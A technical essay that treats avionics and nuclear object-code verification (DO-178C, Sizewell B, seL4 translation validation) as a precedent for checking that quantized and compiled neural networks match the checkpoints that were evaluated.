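# Object-code verification in safety-critical software as a precedent for testing deployed neural networks

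## From source code to machine code, and from checkpoint to deployed model

Object-code verification checks the machine instructions that a processor executes, rather than the source code that programmers wrote. A compiler translates the source code into those instructions and can introduce faults that even a careful review of the source code cannot rule out. Object-code verification matters most for software whose failure can kill people, and the avionics standard DO-178C sets requirements about it for airborne software.

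Neural networks go through a similar process. Developers train and evaluate a network, and then they or others convert it into a smaller, faster form for a phone, a server or an aircraft computer. The evaluation therefore describes the original network rather than the converted one people use.

### The two chains

Conventional software development begins with requirements, which state what the system has to do. Programmers write source code to meet them. A compiler translates the source code into object code, the instructions for one kind of processor, and a linker joins the pieces into a file ready to load. That file runs on the target computer, the processor and platform used in service. The compiler is itself a chain of smaller translations. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a C compiler that takes a program through 14 passes and eight intermediate languages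 to produce assembly code.

The chain for a neural network starts with data. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its outputs on the data are good enough. The weights are saved in a file called a checkpoint. The reference checkpoint is the one that the developer evaluated, and it usually uses 16 or 32 bits for each weight. Several conversions can follow. Export converts the network from a training framework such as PyTorch into a graph of operations that other programs can read. Quantization represents the weights, and sometimes the activations (the intermediate values that the network computes), with fewer bits. A deep-learning compiler turns the graph into machine code for a given chip. The deployed artifact consists of the transformed weights and the compiled code.

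| | Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Requirements | Data |
| How the first version comes about | Programming | Training |
| What people review or evaluate | Source code | Reference checkpoint |
| Transformation | Compiler and linker | Export, quantization, deep-learning compiler |
| What runs | Object code | Deployed artifact |

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) give the example of a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. They develop the model in PyTorch and convert it with a library such as TensorRT, TVM or ONNX into an executable for a graphics processor (GPU). The conversion is usually necessary because aircraft computers have different memory and timing limits from the machines used for training. It can merge layers, round weights or prune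 parts of the network.

A reviewer can trace a line of source code to the requirement it meets, and DO-178C relies on such links, but nobody can do this for one of a network's millions of weights. Most of the evidence about a network therefore comes from running it, and a test result applies only to the system that was run.

### Checking the product and checking its source

Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *WYSINWYX* ("What You See Is Not What You eXecute") that any method of analysing source code can miss bugs, because computers execute machine code. Howard (2002) described an example from Microsoft in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*. A function reads a password into a 64-byte buffer, uses it, and then overwrites the buffer with zeros so that the password does not stay in memory. The source code looks correct, but the optimizer removed the overwriting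 step from the compiled program because nothing read the buffer afterwards, so the password stayed in memory.

Removing the overwriting is not a compiler bug, because the program's output is the same without it. The C coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI) warn that optimizers may delete code whose removal does not alter the program's behaviour. Whether a deletion alters behaviour depends on how behaviour is defined. To prove a compiler correct, Leroy defines it as whether the program finishes, runs forever or crashes, together with its trace of inputs and outputs. This definition does not cover a password left in memory, so two programs can be equivalent under it and still differ in what matters to a security reviewer.

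The harm a compiler bug can do also depends on how the program is verified. Leroy observes that compiler bugs do less harm where people rely on testing alone, because the tests run the compiled program and so exercise the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's, though he adds that the compiler's mistakes are notoriously hard to expose. Proofs and static analyses are more vulnerable because they nearly always concern the source code, so a compiler bug can invalidate them without anyone noticing.

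Much of the evidence about neural networks comes from testing, but the tests often run a different executable from the one that ships. A benchmark score applies to a checkpoint together with the software that ran it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) held weights, prompts and hardware fixed and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads a language model and generates text with it. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems under the reference library and 61.9% under an engine called Ollama. That was the widest gap in their main experiment, and most of it was due to Ollama, since the model scored between 73.5% and 78.3% under the other four engines. Some of the variation came from default settings that a careful user could correct.

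Still, the result shows that the analogy is imperfect. A language standard defines what a C program means, though it leaves the compiler some freedom. A file of weights does not determine a network's exact outputs, because it does not fix the order or precision of the arithmetic. To compare a deployed model with its checkpoint, a tester must therefore first choose how to run the checkpoint.

### Rounding

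Suppose a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.2. Weights of 0.43 and 0.47 both become 0.4, and a weight of 0.51 becomes 0.6.

Quantization is therefore many-to-one. A stored value of 0.4 could have come from 0.43 or 0.47, and two checkpoints that differ in every weight can yield the same artifact. If those checkpoints score differently on a test, the artifact's score under fixed conditions can match at most one of theirs. Rounding can also widen the gap between weights. The weights 0.47 and 0.51 are 0.04 apart before rounding and 0.2 apart after it, because the rounding boundary at 0.5 lies between them.

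Practical formats add a complication, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains for GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers. Its common formats group the weights into blocks and store a scale for each block and a small integer code, often of 4 bits, for each weight. Multiplying the scale by the code gives roughly the original weight. With a scale of 0.2, the three weights above get the codes 2, 2 and 3. But the quantizer searches for the scale that gives the block the smallest error, and that scale can shift. At 0.21, all three weights would get the code 2 and come back as 0.42. This small change in the scale moves every weight in the block and erases the difference between 0.47 and 0.51.

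Some recipes also set their ranges by running the network on a sample of calibration data, so the artifact depends on that sample. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, used the same recipe with two separate draws of 256 images to build 8-bit versions of ResNet 50, a standard image classifier. The two builds disagreed on 3.44% of the 7,854 test images. The build used in the main comparison disagreed with the original network on not much more, 4.07%.

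### The order of addition

Quantization changes numbers on purpose. Compilation can change them even when every weight stays as it was.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold 2^24 (16,777,216) but not 2^24 + 1. A computer that adds 1 to 2^24 rounds the sum back down to 2^24. As a result, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1, although both equal 1 in exact arithmetic. Because floating-point addition is not associative, sums that are mathematically equivalent need not be computationally equivalent, as Monroe and Job (2020) point out in *Computationally Inequivalent Summations and Their Parenthetic Forms*.

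A compiler that reorders additions can therefore change a program's results, and some compilers do this to make the program faster. For example, a loop that adds up a list one item at a time might become one that keeps two running totals in parallel and adds them together at the end. According to *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, Intel's compiler made such rearrangements unless the user selected a stricter mode. *Verificarlo* (2015) documents a more serious case involving a summation routine that carries a correction term to recover the digits lost to rounding. With relaxed floating-point rules and full optimization, the compiler simplified the correction away, leaving an uncorrected sum. Two accuracy-checking tools that worked on the source gave identical readings for the original and the damaged version, while a tool that worked after optimization detected the difference.

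Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and a GPU splits each sum among many threads. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran language models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). The models always chose the most probable next word, so nothing was random by design. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same question gave 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead. Each word depends on the words before it, so the two answers differed from that point on. For one reasoning model at 16-bit precision, accuracy on a small set of competition problems varied across the twelve configurations with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. At 32 bits, accuracy on that set did not vary.

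Rane found much smaller effects in classifiers. All 34 strict 32-bit conversions, made with four different converters, reproduced every decision of the original networks, although the raw outputs differed by up to 0.0045. This is a single-author preprint, and the phone software ran on desktop-type processors. Still, the contrast with Yuan and colleagues' results is easy to explain, because a classifier makes one decision per input, here with 32-bit precision, while a reasoning model makes thousands in sequence, each depending on the previous ones.

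Compilation can also affect how weights are rounded, since a quantizer is itself a compiled program. Many processors can compute a·b + c in one instruction that rounds once, where separate instructions would round twice, and compilers differ in whether they use it. Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights by the same recipes on two platforms. In three of the four formats the files differed, because the extra rounding led the quantizer's search to choose different scales. One compiler setting made the files match in all four formats. The effect on quality seems to have been slight. In the format where they measured it, the two versions predicted text equally well within the margin of error.

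### Two ways to carry evidence across

All this leads to one question: when does evidence about the input of a transformation count as evidence about its output?

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, a proposal for aircraft that detect other aircraft by camera, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) say that if quantization or a similar technique makes the running model differ from the trained one, developers should compute the performance metrics on the running model. If they don't, they have to verify that the difference between the two models is within acceptable bounds.

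Repeating the tests is the more direct approach. Durand and colleagues accept quantization in their runway detector because the conversion is deterministic and the final certification metrics come from the converted model. This approach doesn't require anyone to trust or understand the converter, but the tests must be repeated for each new artifact, and there can be many. One GGUF publisher whose files Liu and Tsai examined offered a single small model in 23 quantized versions. Developers also can't simply rerun a proof about the original network on the converted one.

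Testers also have to know that the file they tested is the file that people run. A developer's digital signature on the original weights does not establish which quantized file a user should accept. None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories in Liu and Tsai's survey recorded the full build environment that an independent party would need to reproduce the file with confidence. Rebuilding can still help locate a fault. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of public model files that do not work, compares several suspect files with fresh conversions of the original checkpoints. If the fresh conversion does clearly better on the same tasks, the fault is in the public file.

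Arguing equivalence means showing that a transformation's output is related to its input in a way that lets evidence about the input carry over. Leroy states the aim for compilers as an implication: if the source program satisfies its specification, then the compiled program satisfies it too. An engineer can prove this once for the whole compiler, or check each compiled output against its source. Whatever people established about the original must remain true, but the two versions need not behave identically, a condition that quantized neural networks would almost never meet. For a network, this usually means a tolerance, such as the error margin in an experiment by Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

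The hard part is choosing what must stay the same after conversion. One of Rane's 8-bit conversions of ResNet 50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but about one decision in 25 changed (an item whose answer changes is called a flip). The two networks are equivalent in accuracy, but not for someone whose evidence was that the original handled particular images correctly, because matching accuracy gives no reason to think the converted network still handles those images correctly.

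Testers can also combine the two approaches. Before converting anything, Rane picked the 200 images on which the original network was least confident, then ran only those through each converted version. At least one of the 200 answers changed in all 40 image-classifier builds that altered 0.5% or more of the decisions on the full test set.

The first cases below are avionics, the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the seL4 operating-system kernel and compilers, because engineers there have already had to answer the question for compiled code. The later cases concern neural networks, where the same question has much less settled answers: aviation's emerging rules for trained models, the helicopter experiment, proofs about networks, quantized language models and compiler faults in served models.

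## Avionics: what DO-178C asks of compiled code

Civil aviation has had rules about compiled code since at least 1992, when the US standards body RTCA published DO-178B. RTCA replaced it with DO-178C in December 2011, and the European body EUROCAE publishes the same standard as ED-12C. Neither edition is law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lists DO-178C as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that airborne software meets the airworthiness rules.

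DO-178C has two requirements for compiled code that are easy to confuse. Developers of Level A to D software must test the executable object code against the software's requirements. For Level A software, they must also find and verify any instructions the compiler or linker added that have no counterpart in the source code.

### Testing the compiled program

Before programming starts, a team writes high-level requirements, which describe what the software has to do, and usually low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. The tests come from these requirements, and the team runs them on the executable object code. Table A-6 of DO-178C lists five objectives for this testing:

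| Objective for the executable object code | Software levels |
|---|---|
| It complies with the high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| It is robust with respect to the high-level requirements | A, B, C, D |
| It complies with the low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| It is robust with respect to the low-level requirements | A, B, C |
| It is compatible with the target computer | A, B, C, D |

Reviews of source code count towards a different table, so even a perfect review leaves all five of these objectives open.

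Suppose a program is required to start a backup fuel pump when the pressure falls below 20 units. A compliance test gives the program pressures of 25, 20 and 15 and checks when the pump starts. A robustness test gives it input that should never occur, such as a pressure of −40 or no signal from the sensor. Testers can judge the response only if a requirement specifies it. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, therefore notes that robustness tests can reveal gaps in the requirements, which the developer has to fill.

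Compatibility with the target computer is a separate objective because correct logic can still fail on a particular processor. A program that multiplies 300 by 300 gets 90,000 on a desktop computer. If the target computer holds the result in an unsigned 16-bit register, whose largest value is 65,535, the result wraps around to 24,464. Differences in timing and memory can also cause failures. Compatibility therefore has to be checked again when the processor changes, even if the software stays the same, and the FAA expects in its guide that developers will always have at least a minimal set of hardware/software integration tests to rerun.

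Level D, the grade for software whose failure would have only minor effects, shows how much DO-178C relies on these tests. DO-178C dropped the Level D objectives for developing low-level requirements and source code, and the FAA does not count Level D source code as part of the data that define the approved design. The developer still has to test the executable object code against the high-level requirements and on the target computer. People evaluate neural networks in a fairly similar way, but aviation accepts so little evidence about a program's internals only where a failure would do little harm.

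### Code that nobody wrote

After testing, the team measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision such as "the gear is down and the speed is low", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition being false while the other is true. If some code remains uncovered, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

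Teams may measure coverage on the source code, the object code or the executable object code. Measuring it on the source code misses any branch that exists only in the compiled program. Section 6.4.4.2.b of DO-178C addresses this for Level A software.

*Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, Morton's white paper from LDRA, which sells tools for this work, compares the wording of DO-178B and DO-178C. DO-178B allowed a team to measure coverage on the source code unless the software was Level A and the compiler generated object code "not directly traceable" to source statements. In that case, the team had to verify the object code further. A team that measured coverage on the object code could read this as requiring nothing more. DO-178C rules out that reading by applying the requirement whichever form of the code the team measured. It also extends the requirement to code that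 comes from a linker or "other means".

DO-178C also defines untraceable code as code that introduces branches or side effects that a reader of the source code would not readily see. One line of source code usually becomes several instructions, but this alone does not make them untraceable. When a + b becomes two loads, an addition and a store, the source already implies all four instructions. A compiler may also insert a call to a library routine for copying memory or doing arithmetic that does not appear in the source.

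The requirement dates from 1992, but DO-178B left it out of the summary tables at the back, so engineers came to know it as a "hidden objective". According to Morton, some companies resisted it. DO-178C lists it as objective 9 of Table A-7. The FAA guide also corrects the name. People had called the requirement source-to-object traceability, but tracing is only a way to find the added code that must be verified.

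### A bounds check, step by step

DO-178B and DO-178C both use the same example of untraceable code, the check that a compiler inserts to keep a program from reading past the end of an array. Suppose a program stores eight temperature readings in positions 0 to 7 and contains this line:

`t := reading(i)`

The line has no branch. But if i were 12, the program would read whatever lies in memory beyond the array, so compilers for some languages, such as Ada, add a check. The compiled code then amounts to five steps:

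1. Load i.
2. Compare i with 7.
3. If i is greater, jump to an error routine.
4. Work out the address of position i.
5. Load the value at that address into t.

(The comparison treats i as an unsigned number. A value of −1 then looks enormous, so a single comparison guards both ends of the array.)

A test with i = 3 runs the source line, and a tool that measures source-code coverage reports 100%. In the compiled program, the same test never takes the jump in step 3 or runs the error routine.

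Morton divides the engineer's task into identifying the added code and verifying its form and function. The engineer can find the check by reading the assembly listing, a readable version of the object code, next to the source. The comparison and the jump stand out because the source line contains neither. To verify the check, the engineer confirms that 7 is the last position in this array and that the program compares i with it, rather than another variable. It also makes sense to see where the jump leads, since an error routine that halts the computer might be worse than a wrong temperature.

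The engineer may do this by review, analysis or test. Testing is often impossible, because in a well-designed program i never leaves the range 0 to 7 and no input can trigger the jump. Morton considers this the better situation. DO-178C requires the team to establish that the added code is correct, but not necessarily to cover it with tests.

### Why full coverage is not enough

Suppose a compiler bug puts an 8 in step 2 instead of a 7. An engineer forces the program to run with i = 3, which returns the right temperature, and with i = 20, which correctly ends in the error routine. Both tests pass, and together they take the branch both ways, so coverage is complete even on the object code. Only a test with i = 8 would expose the fault, because the program would then read the memory just after the array and treat it as a temperature.

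Coverage records which instructions the tests executed. It doesn't show whether an instruction contains the right number or whether code is missing. If the compiler had left out the check altogether, there would be no branch to report as untested.

Arithmetic without branches is an even harder case for coverage. When a compiler reorders a long sum, as described earlier, the result can change, but a single test executes every addition in either version, so coverage is complete for both. The same is true of the long sums in a neural network. Coverage is good at exposing weak tests. If a team finds an unexercised branch, it knows that its tests have established nothing about what happens there.

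### Finding added code in a whole program

Reading every instruction in a real program is far more tedious than reading five. In 2002 the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), a group of aviation regulators from Asia, Europe and the Americas, published CAST-12, a position paper on acceptable ways to check compiled code against its source. One way is to compare the complete program's source code with its assembly listing by hand. The regulator then examines the results and some representative code to gain confidence that the reviewers did this properly.

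The more common way is to study a sample program, which is also described in DO-248C, a collection of answers and discussion papers from the committee that wrote DO-178C. The team writes a small program that contains every kind of construct in the real one, such as loops, case statements and nested routines, and agrees the selection with the regulator. It compiles the sample and examines the object code for anything that the source does not account for. If the compiler has added bounds checks to array accesses, the team knows to verify the check at every array access in the real program. It also checks the link map, the linker's list of what went into the final file, for unexpected library components.

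This saves a great deal of reading, but the results hold only for one compiler with one set of options. Morton reports that people often use this restriction as an argument against updating a compiler, even when the old version has problems that would justify a change. The method also assumes that the compiler translates a construct the same way wherever it occurs. An optimizing compiler may not, since it can treat a loop differently depending on the surrounding code. The team therefore has to confirm that the sample was representative once the real program is complete.

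AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) shows how narrow such evidence can be. AdaCore sells an Ada compiler, and its study follows the CAST-12 approach of identifying untraceable code and verifying it. The study covers code that version 7.4.3 of the GNAT Pro High-Integrity compiler, running on Windows, produces for the PowerPC e500v2 processor, and it records the compiler's exact version output. A team using another version or processor would need to show that the findings still apply. *Rockwell Collins achieves DO-178 certification using traceability analysis*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes AdaCore's approach as used in certification under DO-178B and equally applicable to DO-178C.

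A tool called Rtt-Sto automates part of the comparison. It draws one diagram of the program from the source code and another from the object code. The points are stretches of code that run straight through, and the arrows are the possible jumps between them. The tool then tries to prove that the diagrams have the same shape. The proof would fail for the temperature example because the object code has an extra arrow leading to the error routine, and an engineer would know where to look. The diagrams can match even when the compiler has added something inside one of the straight stretches, so the tool also analyses how the program allocates and writes to memory. Its developers report that they used it on Level A avionics software, that it significantly reduced the manual effort and that the certification authorities accepted the process. This is the developers' own account, but the authorities'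 acceptance is some evidence in favour of the process, since the alternative was to do the analysis by hand.

A team can also measure coverage directly on the object code of the real program. Every bounds check whose jump no test has taken then shows up as a gap, and the team does not have to assume that a sample was representative. Morton recommends this, preferably with a tool that displays source and object code together, which is the kind of product his company sells. He acknowledges that the definition of MC/DC, which depends on pairs of tests for each condition, does not translate easily into machine instructions. Measuring object-code coverage is a sensible way to find added code, but someone still has to check the limit in step 2.

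Spacecraft developers face a similar rule in the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, as quoted in *Traceability from specification to source code*, a discussion on the mailing list of the RTEMS operating system. If a supplier can't verify the traceability between source and object code, for example because the compiler optimizes the program, the rule calls for additional coverage analysis on the object code.

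CAST-12 is no longer current, and LDRA describes it as defunct. Neither of the two FAA circulars of July 2017 covers source-to-object traceability, though they seem like natural successors. The circular in which the FAA accepts DO-178C deals mainly with older software, tools and loading. The other, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance*, covers the analysis of changes, the connections between software components and the handling of errors. Developers instead have the clearer wording of DO-178C itself and DO-248C, which the FAA lists as a supporting document. DO-248C also contains the sample-program method from CAST-12.

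### Data files that change behaviour

The evidence so far has concerned instructions, but aircraft software also reads data files, and changing a file can change how the same instructions behave. DO-178C, unlike DO-178B, has objectives for these files. It uses the term parameter data item for a set of data that influences the software's behaviour without changing the executable object code. These data can identify the sensors on a particular aircraft, calibrate equipment or switch optional functions on and off.

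The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) describes a real engine controller that measures the surrounding air pressure with a strain gauge and uses the reading to calculate fuel flow. (The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are not official policy.) The software is Level A, and sensor errors can make the engine flame out. The manufacturer calibrates the sensor during production and loads a table of corrections into the controller's memory. Hundreds or thousands of tables are possible, so creating them all before certification would not be feasible. Certification instead covers the size of the table and the permitted range of its values. The team tests the program with one or several tables, and the manufacturer checks each controller's table when it accepts the finished unit.

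DO-178C sets two objectives for the contents of such files, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Table A-5 Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022) explains how they differ. Objective 8 requires the file to be correct and complete. The file must follow the structure in the high-level requirements, contain nothing beyond it, and have the correct value for every element. Objective 9 requires the verification to have covered every element, which the forum compares to structural coverage of code. A team might meet it by recording which checks cover each element. Objective 8 applies at Levels A to D, and objective 9 only at Levels A to C.

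Under section 6.6 of DO-178C, a team may verify a data file separately from the executable object code if four conditions hold:

- Tests have shown that the program correctly handles any file with the defined structure and attributes.
- The program is robust when a file departs from that structure or those attributes.
- The team can verify all the program behaviour that results from the file's contents.
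- The project's records allow the team to manage the file separately.

If any of the conditions fails, the team has to verify the file and the program together. Under the FAA guide, engineers confirm that the developer has met all the conditions and has a process for deciding when a change to the file requires modifying or reverifying the program.

The pressure table is a good candidate for separate verification, because the program presumably uses every entry in the same way and tests at the ends of the permitted range are decent evidence about the values in between. Checking the range is not enough for the file itself, though. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes a flight-control system whose settings depend on how the manufacturer rigged each aircraft. The program checks that the values are valid, but a wrong value within the valid range could still affect safety, so someone has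 to compare the file with the aircraft. If a tool fills in the file and nobody verifies the result, the developer has to qualify the tool.

A neural network's weights appear to fit the definition of a parameter data item, since they change what the program does without changing its instructions, but objective 8 is hard to meet for them. A manufacturer can measure a pressure sensor and work out what each correction should be, but no requirement determines whether a particular weight should be 0.43 or 0.47. It is also hard to see how anyone could verify all the behaviour that results from the weights of a network that reads camera images. The rules for data files therefore offer no obvious way to show that the contents of a weights file are correct, even if an engineer can show that the file arrived intact and has the right format.

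### Identifying the file on the aircraft

Test results are of little use if the aircraft carries a different file from the one the team tested. DO-178C therefore requires a software configuration index, which identifies the executable object code and any data files and includes the instructions for building and loading them. Before approval, a conformity review must establish that the team can regenerate the executable object code and any data files from the archived source code. According to the FAA guide, the agency's engineers would typically choose to watch the regeneration. The GGUF repositories described earlier lack the build records for such a review.

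Airlines and maintenance crews can load some software into equipment already on the aircraft. For this software, the FAA calls for a part number that can be verified after loading. The part number links the loaded software to an entry in the index, and through that entry to the test results. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) contains the same provision for Europe.

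A damaged file could still carry the right part number, so both regulators also call for protection against corruption and partial loading, to a standard that depends on the software level. A common method is a checksum, a short value calculated from the whole file. The simplest kind adds up all the bytes. If one byte changes from 20 to 21, the total no longer matches and the equipment can reject the file. But if another byte also drops by one, the total stays the same and the check misses both errors. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) catches many more errors of this kind, because it treats the file as one long string of binary digits and keeps the remainder from a special form of division. Neither method stops deliberate tampering if the person who alters the file can also replace the stored value.

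A data file can be intact and have the right part number but still be incompatible with the program that reads it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software describes one aircraft manufacturer that therefore keeps a matrix of which data files are compatible with which hardware and software. The manufacturer also records each file's identity, verification procedure and verification results.

The FAA requires a change impact analysis for modified software to determine what the developer needs to verify again. The FAA lists the processor, the configuration data and the development tools among the changes to consider, so a new version of the compiler calls for an assessment even if the source code is unchanged.

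## Sizewell B and seL4: checking a binary against its source

Under DO-178C, engineers look for instructions that the compiler added, and they test the compiled program against its requirements. A more ambitious check, called translation validation, shows that the finished binary computes the same results as its source code. Mistakes the compiler makes on other programs do not matter, because the check concerns only the program that people will run.

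Pnueli and colleagues introduced translation validation in 1998, according to *Translation Validation for seL4* (2013), a set of slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre behind the seL4 operating-system kernel. British nuclear engineers had presented much the same idea in 1992, for the Sizewell B power station.

### The program that shuts down a reactor

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, England, which began supplying electricity in 1995. Its primary protection system is a set of computers that monitor the plant and shut the reactor down if a measurement passes a safety limit. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes four redundant channels with two-out-of-four voting, so the reactor shuts down when any two signal for it. A secondary system without computers backs up the primary one. *Verlässliche Systemsoftware*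 (Ulbrich, 2024), a German university lecture on dependable software, gives the primary system's permitted failure rate as one in 10,000 demands.

Redundant channels protect against a broken sensor or a fire in one room, but not against a compiler fault if all four run the same faulty program, because they can then all fail together.

The software was also a public issue. According to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, a minister said in January 1993 that he had received six letters from MPs on behalf of worried constituents and that his officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards. In another answer, recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to operate until the plant's operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

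One team analysed the source code with MALPAS, a set of tools from a British defence research laboratory. Ulbrich reports that this analysis produced about 2,000 comments, none of which pointed to a possible malfunction of the protection system, and that about 8% led to non-critical changes in the source code. The analysis did not cover the binary code that the reactor's computers would run, which was stored in PROM chips, a type of memory that keeps its contents without power. Pavey and Winsborrow (1993) write in *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* that the tools that translate source code into binary could introduce errors. No compiler with a correctness proof was available at the time. Nuclear Electric, where they worked, compared the PROM contents with the source code.

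### Meeting in the middle

The engineers translated both the binary and the source code into a third language, MALPAS Intermediate Language, and compared the two translations. They could not recover the original source from the binary because compilation discards too much. Ulbrich describes the procedure for the parts written in PL/M-86, a simple programming language for Intel processors.

The engineers split the binary on the chips back into the units that the compiler had produced. A disassembler turned the numbers into readable instructions. The tools then used a table of names, generated from the source code, to replace memory addresses with variables, and another program translated the result into the intermediate language.

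For the source code, they expanded abbreviations and translated the program into the same language. MALPAS then worked out how each statement's outputs depended on its inputs. These relationships became postconditions, conditions that must hold after a piece of code has run. The tools paired each source statement with a stretch of the binary, using function calls, loops and branches as landmarks, and people helped where the pairing was doubtful. Finally, MALPAS checked whether each stretch of the binary satisfied the postcondition of its source statement.

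Suppose the source code contains this statement:

`if pressure < limit then trip = 1`

The binary loads the number at address 1000, compares it with the number at address 1002, and stores a 1 at address 1004 if the first is smaller. The table of names lists these addresses as `pressure`, `limit` and `trip`. The postcondition is that `trip` equals 1 if `pressure` was below `limit`, and otherwise keeps its old value. If the compiler had chosen the wrong jump instruction, the binary might also store the 1 when the two numbers are equal. MALPAS would then report a "threat" for the case where `pressure` equals `limit`. A test would catch this error only if it used equal numbers, as with the faulty bounds check earlier.

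### Eleven discrepancies

The protection software had about 100,000 lines, including assembly code and programs for auxiliary processors. Ulbrich reports 11 discrepancies between binary and source, including a serious compiler defect. He attributes this to a 2001 doctoral thesis by Darren Buttle at the University of York and says that the results leaked without official publication. He does not explain what the other ten discrepancies were, and some may have been harmless. He also does not explain how the engineers resolved any of the 11.

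It is therefore hard to say how dangerous the defect was, but the team that analysed the source code could not have found it. Evidence of this kind was scarce. In 1997 Buttle posted *Erroneous Compilations* to a newsgroup about compilers, asking for documented cases of a compiler performing incorrectly.

Pavey and Winsborrow call their technique highly automated. Ulbrich agrees for much of the process but says other parts needed significant manual work, especially marking which statements belonged together. The disassembler did not support floating-point instructions, so the engineers handled those separately. The intermediate language also had only one integer type for all sizes. An 8-bit addition of 200 and 100 wraps around to 44, while a 16-bit addition gives 300. A comparison that ignored integer size could miss a compiler error that used the wrong addition, so the engineers added the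 sizes by hand where they needed them.

The whole assessment of the software took an estimated 250 person-years, including document reviews, source-code analysis and about 55,000 randomly generated tests, so the comparison itself took only part of that effort. Ulbrich warns that a more complex language would make the method harder to apply, and that optimizations such as unrolling a loop (replacing it with several copies of its body) might make it impossible. British nuclear engineers have continued to use MALPAS, and Atkins (2020) announced that it would use the tools on the protection software for Hinkley Point C.

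### A proof that stopped at the C code

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. Its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof to show that roughly 9,500 lines of C code do what the kernel's specification requires. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks every step of that proof. But the proof assumed that the C compiler, gcc, was correct, along with the hardware, the boot code and some assembly code, as Sewell, Myreen and Klein list in slides on their work.

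*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013) removed the need to trust gcc by extending seL4's proof to the compiled binary. The researchers had tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but could not rule out that CompCert's proof and seL4's proof interpreted C differently. This was a concern because operating-system code sometimes breaks the rules of the C standard on purpose.

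The binary proof avoids the problem by starting from the earlier proof's mathematical description of the C code and showing that the binary behaves as that description requires. Neither gcc nor the description has to follow the C standard, as long as the binary and the description agree.

### From machine code to a graph

The first component is a formal model of the ARM instruction set, developed at the University of Cambridge. It defines exactly how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. The model is so long and detailed that reasoning about it by hand would be very tedious.

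A program called a decompiler therefore automates most of the reasoning about the binary. For each instruction, it looks up the effect in the model and proves a small theorem about it. It then joins these theorems along each path through the code. This produces a mathematical function that describes what a piece of machine code does, and a proof that the description is accurate according to the model.

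Next, the tools turn the decompiled function and the C function into graphs. Each node is a calculation, a decision or a call to another function, and the arrows show which nodes can come next. Pointers in the C code become 32-bit numbers, and reading a field of a data structure becomes reading memory at a calculated address. Both graphs then use the same few operations, such as addition, comparison and bit shifts, so a program can compare them directly.

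The tool compares the source and the binary one function at a time. When a function calls another, the tool assumes that the source and binary versions of the called function return the same results for the same inputs, and it checks that function separately. This splits a proof about the whole kernel into a few hundred smaller ones.

### What has to match in a three-line function

Sewell and colleagues illustrate the method with a C function that averages two whole numbers:

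```
uint avg (uint i, uint j) {
  return (i + j) / 2;
}
```

gcc translates it into three instructions. The code on the left is the machine code in hexadecimal:

```
e0810000   add r0, r1, r0   (put the sum of both inputs in r0)
e1a000a0   lsr r0, r0, #1   (move its bits one place to the right)
e12fff1e   bx  lr           (go back to the calling function)
```

The compiler has replaced the division by a shift. Shifting a binary number one place to the right halves it and drops any remainder, just as dropping the last digit of a decimal number divides it by ten. The decompiler extracts this function from the machine code, where >>> means a shift to the right:

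avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

By convention, C programs on ARM processors pass the first two inputs in registers r0 and r1 and return the result in r0. The inputs therefore match if r0 = i and r1 = j at the start. What remains to prove is that the outputs match for all 32-bit numbers i and j:

(i + j) / 2 = (j + i) >>> 1

The tool proves this with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or establishes that none exist. The tool gives the solver a formula that is true when the two sides differ. No values of i and j make it true, so the two functions agree on every input. Testing all 2^64 possible pairs at a billion pairs per second would take almost 600 years.

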